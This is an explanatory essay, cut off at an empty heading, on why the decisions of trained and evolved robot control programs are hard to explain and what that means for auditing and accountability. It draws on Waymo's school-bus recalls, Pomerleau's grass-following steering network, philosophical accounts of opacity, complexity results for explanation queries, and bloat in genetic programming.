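# Why a robot's learned decisions are hard to explain, and what that means for accountability

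## What it means to ask a robot why

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do and then does it. Engineers used to write the programs that do the computing by hand, and for many factory machines they still do. Driverless cars, robot arms, surgical robots and drones increasingly run on programs produced by automatic search or by training on data, and often nobody, including the developers, can read such a program and find the reason for a particular movement. This is a nuisance in a laboratory and a more serious problem on a public road, where investigators have to establish what went wrong and regulators have to decide whether the robot may keep operating.

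What would count as a "reason" is also not obvious. People who ask a robot's maker "why did it do that?" want several different things. A recent case from American roads, which has an unusually full public record, helps distinguish them.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its hinged stop sign is out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. In the autumn of 2025, cars run by Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, kept breaking this rule in Austin and Atlanta. Typically a car slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

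In December 2025 Waymo explained why its cars had driven past the stop arms of school buses, in a recall filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo designs its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, its software could determine that the car "may be impeding" the bus, and it then moved the car out of the way, past the stop arm. The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. Waymo traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, widely deployed from mid-September, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a corrected version on every affected car between 5 and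 17 November.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. The regulator wrote that most of the incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, and that it wanted to find the causes. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

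One of the later passes happened differently. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came upon a school bus that was loading children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the sequence in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles went past the bus in another lane. The car's software then sent a question to remote assistance, the people who advise Waymo's cars from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed. The board has not yet determined a probable cause.

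### Making the counts agree

The published figures look inconsistent, mostly because they are counts of different things. NHTSA first estimated 2,000 vehicles when it opened its initial investigation in October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo, which owns all the cars, then counted 3,067 with the faulty software. The new query covers 2,895, which is 172 fewer, and NHTSA does not explain the drop in its published summary.

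Individual incidents are harder to explain. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November 2025. Cameras on Austin's school buses caught Waymo vehicles passing illegally 19 times between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Waymo's explanation therefore leaves out at least seven of Austin's passes, unless the company had not yet matched those citations to its logs. Atlanta's schools counted six more passes from May to 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any of these that happened before late August cannot have been caused by the August release.

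Did the fix work? The Austin school district complained that five passes came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo called its update complete, an episode in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those five are weak evidence. The district's 19 all fall on or before 14 November, when Waymo was still installing the update, and the cars in question may have been running the old version. The next ones are better evidence. Austin recorded a 20th violation by 1 December and four more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, which makes 24. (A later article, Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, has 23 for Austin, and nine for Atlanta.)

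NHTSA must have records beyond these local tallies. The two districts recorded 25 passes before the fix was complete and about eight more by the end of January. If NHTSA counted all 25, it must also have counted at least 26 after the fix for those to be the majority. The rest must come from later months, other cities or Waymo's own files. NHTSA had asked Waymo for every alleged pass, whether or not the police had issued a citation.

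A majority also doesn't show whether a car became less likely to pass any given bus after the fix. By Waymo's account, its cars encountered school buses thousands of times a week in the following year, but nobody outside the company can work out the rate without the number of encounters before and after the fix. Waymo's own claim has a similar gap, because a citation in Austin requires a camera to catch the pass and the police to confirm it, and the months since March include the summer holiday. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the accident investigators took up one more Austin case, from 25 March. Quite possibly, the November fix dealt with one cause and a later update dealt with others that remained.

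### Three meanings of "why"

An engineer, a product manager and a judge could all ask why the car went, and each would want something different.

The engineer wants the *causal reason*, which is the input or internal computation without which the robot would have acted differently. In the recall report, the causal reason is that the software calculated that the car might be in the bus's way. The product manager wants the *design reason*, which is the purpose for which the developers, or the training or evolution they set up, selected the behaviour. Waymo built its cars to give way to buses. The judge wants a *justifying reason*, which is a fact that makes the action right under a rule or standard. Waymo offered none for these passes, and conceded in the recall report that the cars had proceeded "when it was not appropriate to do so".

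NHTSA had asked for all three, in separate numbered questions, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for the causal factors behind the passes and a brief explanation of the decision-making in each one. It also asked for Waymo's reasons for each relevant design change, and whether Waymo believed its approach complied with every applicable school bus law, and on what basis.

Mixing these up leads to bad arguments. Waymo's public replies rely on comparisons with human drivers. It told CBS News that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that, after the November update, the company claimed to beat human drivers around school buses too. If these figures hold up, they may justify having the fleet on the road, but they don't justify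 driving past a particular bus or explain why the car did it. Another comparison with human drivers is less flattering. Austin's police told FOX 7 Austin that they had issued more than 7,000 school bus violations to all vehicles, but that about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo had 24 violations. This comparison is a little unfair because Waymo's count covers a whole fleet, but the cars share their software, so a correction to one should correct them all.

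The recall report bases its causal claim on a comparison between software versions. The give-way feature was there before August and did no harm, and the passes began after the new prediction method arrived. This suggests the claim is right, but a *counterfactual test*, which means changing one thing and running the system again to see whether the action changes, would give stronger evidence. For example, one could replay a recorded encounter with the old prediction method and keep everything else the same. Waymo may well have done this. It mentions a "successful validation" of the fix but does not describe it.

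### Why go rather than stay?

Most questions about a robot's behaviour imply a comparison that the speaker doesn't state. Someone who asks why a Waymo pulled away from a school bus wants to know why it went *rather than stayed*, because they expected it to stay. Such a question is called contrastive, and an answer can be true without addressing the contrast. For example, "The car might have been impeding the bus" gives a reason for going but doesn't explain why that reason outweighed the bus's red lights and stop arm.

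Waymo came closer to the contrast when it described the fix. It wrote that the new software does not prioritize moving out of the way over remaining stationary for a bus with its signals on. This implies that the old software could take both considerations into account and rank them wrongly.

Other passes need different explanations. NHTSA opened its first investigation after an event in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A car came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, then steered round its front and down the far side, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's explanation, reported in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, was that the lights and the stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. If so, the software never received the reason to stay, so it could not have ranked that reason wrongly. (Waymo dates the first known case of the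 recalled defect to the same day, but describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, so these may be two separate events.) On 12 January, the software had apparently not determined whether the signals were on, and a human agent gave it the wrong answer. Nobody has published whether the car would have stayed if the agent had typed "Yes".

The three passes would look much the same to a bystander, but reordering the software's priorities would fix only the recalled defect. The Atlanta car needed a better view or a more cautious assumption about what it could not see, and the January car needed a better-informed assistant. One can also change the contrast and ask why a car passed this bus when it had stopped properly for others. The answer then has to be something particular to this bus, such as its angle or the traffic around it, which a general account of the software's priorities will not include.

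### The loop and the policy

These faults occur at different points in a loop that every robot runs. Sensors take measurements. Software uses them to estimate what is nearby (for a driverless car, perhaps a bus, two red lights and a child), predicts what those things will do next and picks a movement. Motors and brakes carry it out, the scene changes, and the sensors measure again, many times a second. A car's decision to pass a bus is therefore a series of small decisions. For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to show, alongside the video, the paths the car had planned and the trajectories it had predicted for everyone else, which come from the middle of the loop.

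The program that turns what a robot senses into what it does is its *policy*. Developers get one in three main ways.

An engineer can write a robot's rules by hand, for example that a self-driving car must stay stopped while a school bus shows red lights. Anyone with access to the code can find that rule and dispute it. Large hand-written programs are hard to follow too, but someone wrote each line for a reason.

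Developers can evolve a program through *genetic programming*, in which they write only a way to score programs, and a search recombines, mutates and selects programs according to their scores. A close relative is Eureqa, a program by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson that fits formulas to data and does not control a robot. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Eureqa starts from random combinations of pieces such as plus, minus, sine and cosine and alters them until a formula fits. Nobody chooses the terms of the result, although Eureqa's formulas are short, usually with about a dozen adjustable numbers.

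Developers can instead train the robot. They set up a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. An automatic procedure then adjusts these strengths until the network's outputs match a set of examples. What the network learns is spread across all the connection strengths, of which there may be millions, and no single one stands for "stop for the bus".

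Real robots mix these methods. Waymo did not disclose in the recall report whether the prediction method it changed was written by programmers or trained on data. This affects how much of Waymo's explanation anyone could check by reading the code.

### Audit and accountability

Nearly everything public about why the cars went comes from Waymo. An *audit* is an examination, by someone other than the developer, of whether a system meets a stated standard. The November fix does not seem to have had an audit before the cars continued driving. In early December 2025 the Austin school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for four hours of testing, but Waymo brought the two cars and made the requests. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, wondered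 in ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* whether the company would let a third party check the work. The nearest thing to an audit so far is the query by NHTSA, an outside body, into whether the remedy was adequate.

*Accountability* is the duty of an identifiable party to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Here the party is easy to identify, since Waymo owns the cars, controls the software and receives the citations by post. The consequences are less settled. Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children ride the buses, and Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News. The vehicle safety specialist Koopman asks, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, what should make a company withdraw its cars once it has documented proof that they are breaking road rules. A company can answer that question,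 pay a fine or withdraw a fleet without knowing the causal reason, but it needs that reason to repair the fault, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause leaves the real one in place.

### Pomerleau's network and the grass

An early driving network shows how a robot can perform well for the wrong reason without anyone noticing. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a robotics student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was teaching a computer to steer a Humvee, a military vehicle. A camera recorded the road while he drove, and a neural network learned to associate the images with his steering. After a few minutes, he would let the network drive by itself. It did well until one day the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash.

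He knew the design reason because he had set up the training himself, to make the network steer as he did. He had the program and could inspect every number in it, but he still didn't know the causal reason. According to Scientific American, he found it back in the laboratory, only after extensive tests of how the network responded to different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to work out which way the road went, and the bridge had no grass. On the roads where it had driven well, the grass ran alongside the road, so following the grass would have looked the same as following the road.

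## What makes a decision-making system a black box

Pomerleau could read every number in his network, but it was still a black box to him because he could observe its inputs and outputs without being able to follow how it got from one to the other. A Waymo's software is also a black box to its riders, but that is because the company doesn't show it to them, so they need a different kind of help than Pomerleau did.

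Whether a system is a black box, or *opaque*, depends on who is asking and what they want to know. Waymo's engineers could tell NHTSA that a car had calculated it might be impeding a bus, which no bystander could have known, but they may not have known why the car reached that result for one bus and not for another.

Philosophers developed the idea for computer simulations, such as climate models. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". This opacity can end if the person learns the missing elements. A process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque to people because they contain more steps than anyone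 could examine.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never settles which elements of a computation are relevant, and that the answer depends on what the investigator wants to find out. One can divide the same computation into a few large steps or billions of small ones. For a driverless car, the large steps might be estimating what is nearby, predicting how it will move and picking a path, and an engineer can log the result of each. The small steps are single multiplications, too many for anyone to go through, though it's doubtful that anyone needs to.

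Beisbart worries that if relevance depends on people's projects, opacity becomes a matter of arbitrary interests. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition works well for a scientific method. But after a robot accident, the interests are less arbitrary because a regulator or a court sets the questions, so it seems better to define opacity relative to those questions.

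### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) sorts opacity by its source into three forms: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between how the computation works and how people understand things. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* calls her article "incredibly influential" but criticizes it for never defining opacity itself.

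Secrecy is the simplest reason a decision-making system is a black box. A company or government agency keeps the program to itself, perhaps to protect a trade secret. A court order can end the secrecy, and so can a regulator with the power to demand answers, as NHTSA did with Waymo.

Even after a robot's code is disclosed, most judges lack the skill to read it, and so do most people whom the robot might injure. An expert can read it for them.

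A trained network combines thousands or millions of numbers at once, whereas people reason with a handful of considerations they can name. The numbers need not correspond to anything in particular, and a single unit may contribute to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more features than it has units (researchers call this superposition). This mismatch is a form of opacity that neither a court order nor an expert can remove. A court can only compel a developer to hand over what it has, and a developer that doesn't understand the network has no explanation to give. An expert witness can confirm that the arithmetic is correct and still be unable to explain what it means.

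Humphreys's definition covers every kind of opacity on Burrell's list, because a person who has been denied the code also fails to know the relevant elements. Burrell's list is more useful for deciding what to do about the problem, because it distinguishes between the kinds. There is some dispute about whether opacity always comes from human limitations, and Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not. An investigator can probably leave this question open, since a better expert would not help in either case.

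One form of opacity can hide another. Waymo has not said whether its new prediction method is a trained network. That is secrecy, and a court order would end it. If the method turned out to be a trained network, the court would then have to deal with the mismatch.

### Three awkward cases

Suppose a robot's whole policy is a table with about a billion rows, one for each combination of thirty yes-or-no sensor readings, and the maker publishes it. Nothing is secret, and looking up a row takes little skill. If someone asks why the robot braked, the answer is that the row for those readings contains "brake". Counterfactual tests are also easy, since thirty more lookups show what the robot would have done if any one reading had been different.

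Yet nobody could read the whole table, which would take 34 years at one row a second. A computer could search it for a specified fault, such as accelerating when the pedestrian sensor reads "yes". Extracting a rule that a person could keep in mind is much harder, and there may be no such rule. If training filled in the table, perhaps nobody knows why a particular row contains "brake". The same table is therefore transparent to the same person for some questions and opaque for others.

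A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that branches after each answer, and it can have a million end points, called leaves. If the tree is balanced, about twenty questions lead to each leaf, so a patient person can follow any single decision from start to finish, though a lopsided tree can have much longer paths. The tree is opaque if the relevant elements are the million leaves, but not if they are the twenty questions behind one decision. The twenty answers guarantee the outcome, but they may explain it poorly, because some of the questions may have been irrelevant in this case and included only to sort other cases.

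Finally, suppose a one-line program brakes if the obstacle is closer than *K* metres, and its maker keeps *K* secret. Though short, the program is opaque to everyone who doesn't know *K*. A court order would reveal *K*, but may not be necessary. Anyone who can place obstacles in front of the robot can halve the range of possible values with each trial, so twenty trials are enough to pick out *K* from a million candidates. This works because *K* is a threshold. If *K* were instead a cryptographic key that scrambled the readings before the program used them, trials would reveal practically nothing, and the court order would be essential.

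### Explanation as a computing problem

The question of which of the tree's twenty answers mattered can be made precise. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures how interpretable a kind of model is by how much computing it takes to answer questions about a single decision. The paper considers models with yes-or-no inputs, written as 1s and 0s, and a yes-or-no output.

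A small braking rule is enough to illustrate their queries. Let a robot brake if

2·pedestrian + wet + near ≥ 2

and let the input be (1, 0, 1), which means that there is a pedestrian, the road is dry and an obstacle is near. The sum is 3, so the robot brakes.

The *minimum change required* is the smallest number of inputs to flip to change the decision. Here it is one, because without the pedestrian the sum falls to 1 and the robot doesn't brake.

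A *sufficient reason* is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other inputs take. The query is to find the smallest such set. Here the pedestrian alone guarantees braking, because it contributes 2, which is enough even if the road is dry and nothing is near.

*Counting completions* means fixing some inputs, leaving the rest blank and counting the ways to fill in the blanks that produce a "yes". With the pedestrian fixed at 1, all four completions lead to braking. With only "near" fixed at 1, three of the four do, and the exception is a dry road with no pedestrian. If each blank is equally likely to be 1 or 0, independently of the others, these fractions are the probabilities of braking.

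For the input (1, 0, 1), the pedestrian both guarantees braking and makes the difference between braking and not braking. If the road is also wet, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the sum is 4. The pedestrian still guarantees braking, but without the pedestrian the sum is 2 and the robot brakes anyway. No single input is now a causal reason, because preventing braking requires changing two inputs at once, for example by removing the pedestrian and drying the road. An investigator who changed only one input at a time would wrongly conclude that none of the inputs mattered.

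For rules of this form, the minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason are quick to find, even with thousands of inputs. When the decision is "yes", each input's importance is its weight if the input is 1 and minus its weight if the input is 0. Here the pedestrian input has importance 2, "near" has 1 and "wet" has −1. The minimum change comes from flipping inputs with positive importance, largest first, until the decision changes. The smallest sufficient reason comes from fixing inputs in the same order until they guarantee the decision.

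Barceló and colleagues then worked out how hard the queries are for three kinds of model. *Decision diagrams* (strictly, free binary decision diagrams), which include decision trees, are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions in which no path repeats a question. *Perceptrons* compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as the braking rule does. *Multilayer networks* pass weighted sums through further layers, replacing negative values with zero between layers.

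| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest input changes that flip the decision | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees it | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set of inputs guarantees it | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions that yield "yes" | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

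*Polynomial time* means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes it feasible. For an *NP-complete* problem, one can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For a *coNP-complete* problem, one can quickly check a proposed counterexample instead. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are probably harder still. To find the smallest guarantee in a network, one has to search through sets of inputs and rule out every counterexample to the chosen set. *#P-complete* problems involve counting all the solutions, which is probably even harder.

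Neural networks are hard to explain because they are so flexible. If *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, one unit can compute "not *x*" as 1 − *x*, and another can compute "*x* and *y*" by taking *x* + *y* − 1 and replacing a negative result with zero. Barceló and colleagues show that a network built from such units can be equivalent to any logical circuit. A method that could quickly explain every network could therefore quickly solve every logic puzzle.

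Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees. Suppose a tree for the braking rule first tests whether the road is wet. Its path for the input (1, 0, 1) is then "dry, pedestrian, brake", although the dryness is irrelevant. This is easy to spot in a tiny tree, but no known method quickly finds the smallest reason in every large one. For perceptrons, the smallest reason is easy to find, but counting completions exactly is hard when the weights are very large numbers, though an efficient approximation exists. So neither trees nor linear rules are easier to explain on every query. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that deeper networks can be harder to explain. Under a standard kind of assumption, and for networks whose weights don't have too many digits, the minimum change is harder to find with 36 layers than with 6.

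### How hard is it in practice?

All of these are worst-case results. Under the usual assumptions, they rule out a method that is fast for *every* network and *every* input, but quick answers may still be possible for nearly all the networks people build.

Checking whether a small change to a network's inputs would flip its decision is easy. If the network has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, testing each one takes 1,000 runs, and testing every pair takes another 499,500. Testing every group of five would take about eight trillion runs, so checking every combination becomes impractical as the groups get larger.

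Rough proportions are also easy to estimate. If one runs a network on 10,000 random completions, the share that produces a "yes" will usually be within about one percentage point of the true figure. Barceló and colleagues prove that no efficient method can approximate the count for every multilayer network, but they require the error to be small relative to the count, which is a much stricter demand when the count is tiny. These rare completions may be the ones that matter for safety. If one completion in a billion makes a car drive on when it should stop, 10,000 random runs will almost certainly miss it.

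The paper lists its focus on the worst case as a limitation and doesn't claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability. Its results can also understate how hard a decision is to explain, because an answer that is easy to compute may be useless to a person. If the smallest sufficient reason for a braking decision consisted of 40,000 particular pixels, a judge couldn't use it even though it was correct. Real robots also have graded inputs and outputs, such as brightness and steering angle, which the paper's yes-or-no setting leaves out.

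*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports similar hardness results for tree ensembles, in which many decision trees contribute to one decision. For both tree ensembles and neural networks, it is also hard to find a set of inputs that makes the decision very likely rather than certain. The complexity class of this problem suggests that, in the worst case, it is if anything harder than finding a set that guarantees the decision. Other researchers are looking for models that avoid these difficulties. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) investigates when an ensemble can be explained efficiently, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies the same sort of analysis to models that add up a separate contribution from each input.

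### Can one audit trees but not networks?

The belief that only some programs are fit for audit is older than these proofs. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) gave an influential version in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the draft of a chapter that Cambridge University Press published in 2014. They imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the program never receives the applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and when someone submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

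Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose machine learning program rejects black mortgage applicants and accepts similarly qualified white ones, even though it isn't given their race. If the program is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, they write, it "may prove nearly impossible" to understand why or even how it does this. If it is a decision tree or a Bayesian network (a diagram of which factors make which others more probable), an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in poor areas.

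This is roughly right about trees and networks, and the complexity results support it for every query in the table. A tree also shows the auditor which inputs to investigate, a benefit the table doesn't measure. Someone reading the tree will come across a question about addresses. The auditor could test a neural network, or any other program, by changing the address on each application and running it again, but only if they think of addresses first. Pomerleau likewise had to think of the grass before he could test whether it affected his network.

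The claim about evolved programs is less secure. "Evolved" describes how a program was produced rather than its form, so an evolved program can be a decision tree. Barceló and colleagues have no column for evolved programs, and no single column could cover them, because the complexity depends on what the search is allowed to build. Evolved programs do tend to accumulate surplus code, known as bloat, among other problems. But an auditor can't conclude from the label "evolved" alone that an audit will fail, or from the label "tree" that it will succeed, since the model may be an ensemble of hundreds of trees.

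Decision trees are much easier to audit, but they can't replace every other method without some loss of accuracy. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual explanation that methods that are easy to interpret tend to predict less well than harder-to-interpret ones such as neural networks. This difficulty of interpretation led safety engineers to distrust neural networks even when they were very accurate on the available data, because nobody could prove that they would perform well on every possible input.

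### Is inscrutability a choice?

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll thinks that calling a system inscrutable lets its developers off too lightly. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that the label is a category error because it directs attention to the machinery instead of the people who designed the system, judged it fit for some purpose and put it to use. Those people had reasons for their decisions and can be asked to give them.

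He describes two ways to understand a system without following its mechanism. One is to examine its design: what its makers wanted it to do, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and effects. His example is the news organisation ProPublica's review of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an arrested person will reoffend. ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

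In reply to Burrell, Kroll grants that complexity can make a system inscrutable, but argues that complexity is also a choice and that aircraft are complex systems with robust guarantees of safety. He concedes that learned systems are generally "difficult to understand at a mechanistic level". But if a developer simply applies learning to data without considering what the result should capture, he regards the resulting barrier to understanding as a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and would call the use of inadequate technology malpractice. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, an article on simulations, similarly blames opacity on developers' failure to follow good software engineering practice rather than on human limitations.

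Kroll's argument succeeds completely against secrecy, since Waymo could publish how its prediction method works at any time. The argument also addresses most of the lack of skill, because an institution can document its decisions in plain language, build systems that let outsiders verify those decisions, and pay for experts.

Developers can choose how to deal with the mismatch before a robot goes into service. They can use a simpler model, make every run reproducible or decide not to deploy the robot. If MIRI's trade-off holds, the simpler model may drive worse, but developers can still choose it. Once a learned policy has done something strange on the road, nobody can understand it just by deciding to. The design documents give the design reason, and measurements like ProPublica's show a pattern across many cases, but neither gives the causal reason for one swerve.

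The comparison with aircraft only partly applies to robots. Kroll explains that safety engineers start with properties that must always hold, for example that moving a pilot's control always moves the corresponding surface on the plane, and then add spare actuators so that a single failure can't break the link. Robot makers could similarly place a hand-written rule above a learned policy, so that a car stays put whenever a school bus has its red lights flashing. Nobody would need to understand the learned policy to trust that rule. But the rule depends on the car recognising the lights, which is usually a job for a trained network. In Austin on 12 January, the Waymo car had to query a human about whether the signals were active, and the answer was wrong. The rule would not have kept the car stopped after that answer unless it also required the car to stay put when in doubt.

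Kroll says that understanding may require "careful experimentation". Pomerleau found out about the grass that way, but only after the Humvee had swerved.

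## Why evolved programs are hard to explain

Pomerleau knew he had asked his network to copy his steering. A developer who uses genetic programming provides no example to copy, only a way to score programs. The winning program can be hard to explain even though it often consists of ordinary arithmetic that anyone with school algebra can follow.

### From random trees to a working program

Genetic programming stores each program as a tree. In the tree for *l* − *r*, the minus sign is at the top and *l* and *r* hang below it. Any branch of a larger tree, together with everything under it, is a smaller tree that computes something, so the search can cut up programs, splice the pieces together, and still get programs that run.

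Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, evolved controllers for three simulated machines. Their search goes like this:

1. The computer builds 100 or 1,000 random trees, depending on the task, from a fixed stock of parts: arithmetic operations, comparisons, if-then choices, constants and sensor readings.
2. It scores each program by letting it control the simulated machine from a range of starting states and adding up the rewards.
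3. To select a parent, it draws three programs at random and takes the one with the best score.
4. In *crossover*, it takes two parents, cuts a branch from each and swaps the branches. This produces 45% of the next generation.
5. In *mutation*, it copies some of the best programs and alters their constants slightly, keeping a copy if it scores better than the original. (Other versions replace a whole branch with a new random one.)
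6. It fills most of the remaining places with new random programs and goes back to scoring.

After 1,000 generations, the computer has scored about a million programs on the harder tasks, and it returns the best one it found at each level of complexity. It kept the scores but never produced an explanation of why one program scored better than another.

### Why did *l* − *r* win?

Suppose someone evolves a steering program for a small robot that drives along corridors. The sensor readings *l* and *r* are the distances in metres to the left and right walls, and a positive output turns the robot left. The score is how far the robot gets without touching a wall. After a few hundred generations, the winner is:

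turn = (*l* − *r*) + *l*·0 + (*r* if *l*² is negative, else 0)

The second term multiplies *l* by zero, and the third is always zero because the square of a sensor reading is never negative. This leaves turn = *l* − *r*, so the robot turns towards the side with more room.

This gives a complete causal reason for any turn. If the robot turned left with *l* at 4 and *r* at 2, it did so because 4 − 2 is positive. Anyone can work out, without a laboratory, that it would have gone straight if the readings had been equal.

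The reader still can't say why the robot has this rule and not another. An engineer who had written *l* − *r* by hand could explain that she wanted the robot to stay in the middle. The developer here only wanted the robot to cover distance without collisions, and all anyone can say to explain *l* − *r* is that it scored well.

Other programs may have scored just as well. If every training corridor was 6 metres wide, then, ignoring the robot's width, *l* + *r* was always 6 and *l* − *r* always equalled 2*l* − 6. Robots using either formula would steer identically and get the same score, so which program survived would depend on chance. In a corridor 10 metres wide, the *l* − *r* robot drives down the middle, while the 2*l* − 6 robot stays 3 metres from the left wall. The developer's score therefore cannot have selected *l* − *r* for keeping to the middle of corridors in general, just as Pomerleau's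 training cannot have selected for following roads without grass.

A developer can learn more by experimenting on the search instead of the program. If the developer varies the corridor widths and *l* − *r* keeps winning while 2*l* − 6 disappears, that is decent evidence about what the score rewards. Repeating the search also helps. Hein and colleagues ran their search ten times from scratch on one task and got formulas that used the same sensor readings in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that the task, rather than luck, determined the formula.

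### Bloat and introns

The two useless terms in the steering program are *introns*, a name borrowed from genetics for code that has no effect on what the program does. Introns make up much of *bloat*, the growth of evolved programs without a matching gain in score. Early researchers were baffled to find that when a search ran long enough, nearly all the code it produced was introns.

In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) measured how much of an evolved tree is inactive. Their method runs the tree on the training data and records the output of every branch. Where two branches give the same outputs, it replaces the larger with the smaller. The whole steering program gives the same outputs as its branch *l* − *r*, so a single replacement would remove 13 of its 16 parts (counting *l*² as *l*·*l*).

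They applied the method to programs that predict quantities such as house prices and the strength of concrete. Each search maintained a population of 100 programs for 100 generations, with no limit on program size so that bloat could develop. Removing the inactive code shrank the average tree by between half and two-thirds.

Only the two-to-threefold reduction measures introns. The paper also reports reductions of up to twentyfold, but these come from looser settings that merge branches with merely similar outputs, which removes working code. The best programs performed much worse as a result, and in one example the tree was cut down to a single part, which the paper acknowledges is of little use.

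Even that figure depends on the training data, because "inactive" means inactive on the inputs the researchers tried. Suppose the steering program contained the term "*r* if *l* is greater than 20, else 0". In 6-metre corridors this term is always zero, so the method would delete it. In an open car park it would start to affect the steering. An auditor who read only the tidied program would not see the term, even though the robot's own program still contains it.

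In *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012) list five theories of why introns arise and report no consensus.

- **Protection.** Crossover usually damages a good program, but a cut inside an intron is harmless. Padded programs therefore have more offspring that work as well as they do.
- **Removal bias.** Introns tend to be small branches low in the tree. Replacing one with a larger branch leaves the score alone and makes the tree bigger.
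- **Depth of the change.** This extends removal bias with the observation that the depth at which crossover or mutation alters a tree is correlated with how well the offspring scores.
- **The search space.** There are many more long ways than short ways to write the same program. Once the search stops finding improvements, it drifts among equally good programs, most of which are long.
- **Crossover bias.** Repeated crossover produces a lot of tiny trees that are too small to do the task. Larger trees outcompete them, and the average size rises.

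Banzhaf and Bakurov expected more bloat when crossover was frequent and mutation rare. They found the opposite, and inferred that mutation was doing more damage and programs were growing in response, as the protection theory predicts. This result is hard to explain with any theory that depends on crossover alone. It doesn't rule out removal bias, because mutation can also replace a small useless branch with a bigger one. Several of these theories could be partly right.

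If the protection theory is right, some lines in an evolved program helped its ancestors survive the search but have nothing to do with driving. A reader can't learn what those lines are for by studying the robot's behaviour.

### What it costs to keep programs short

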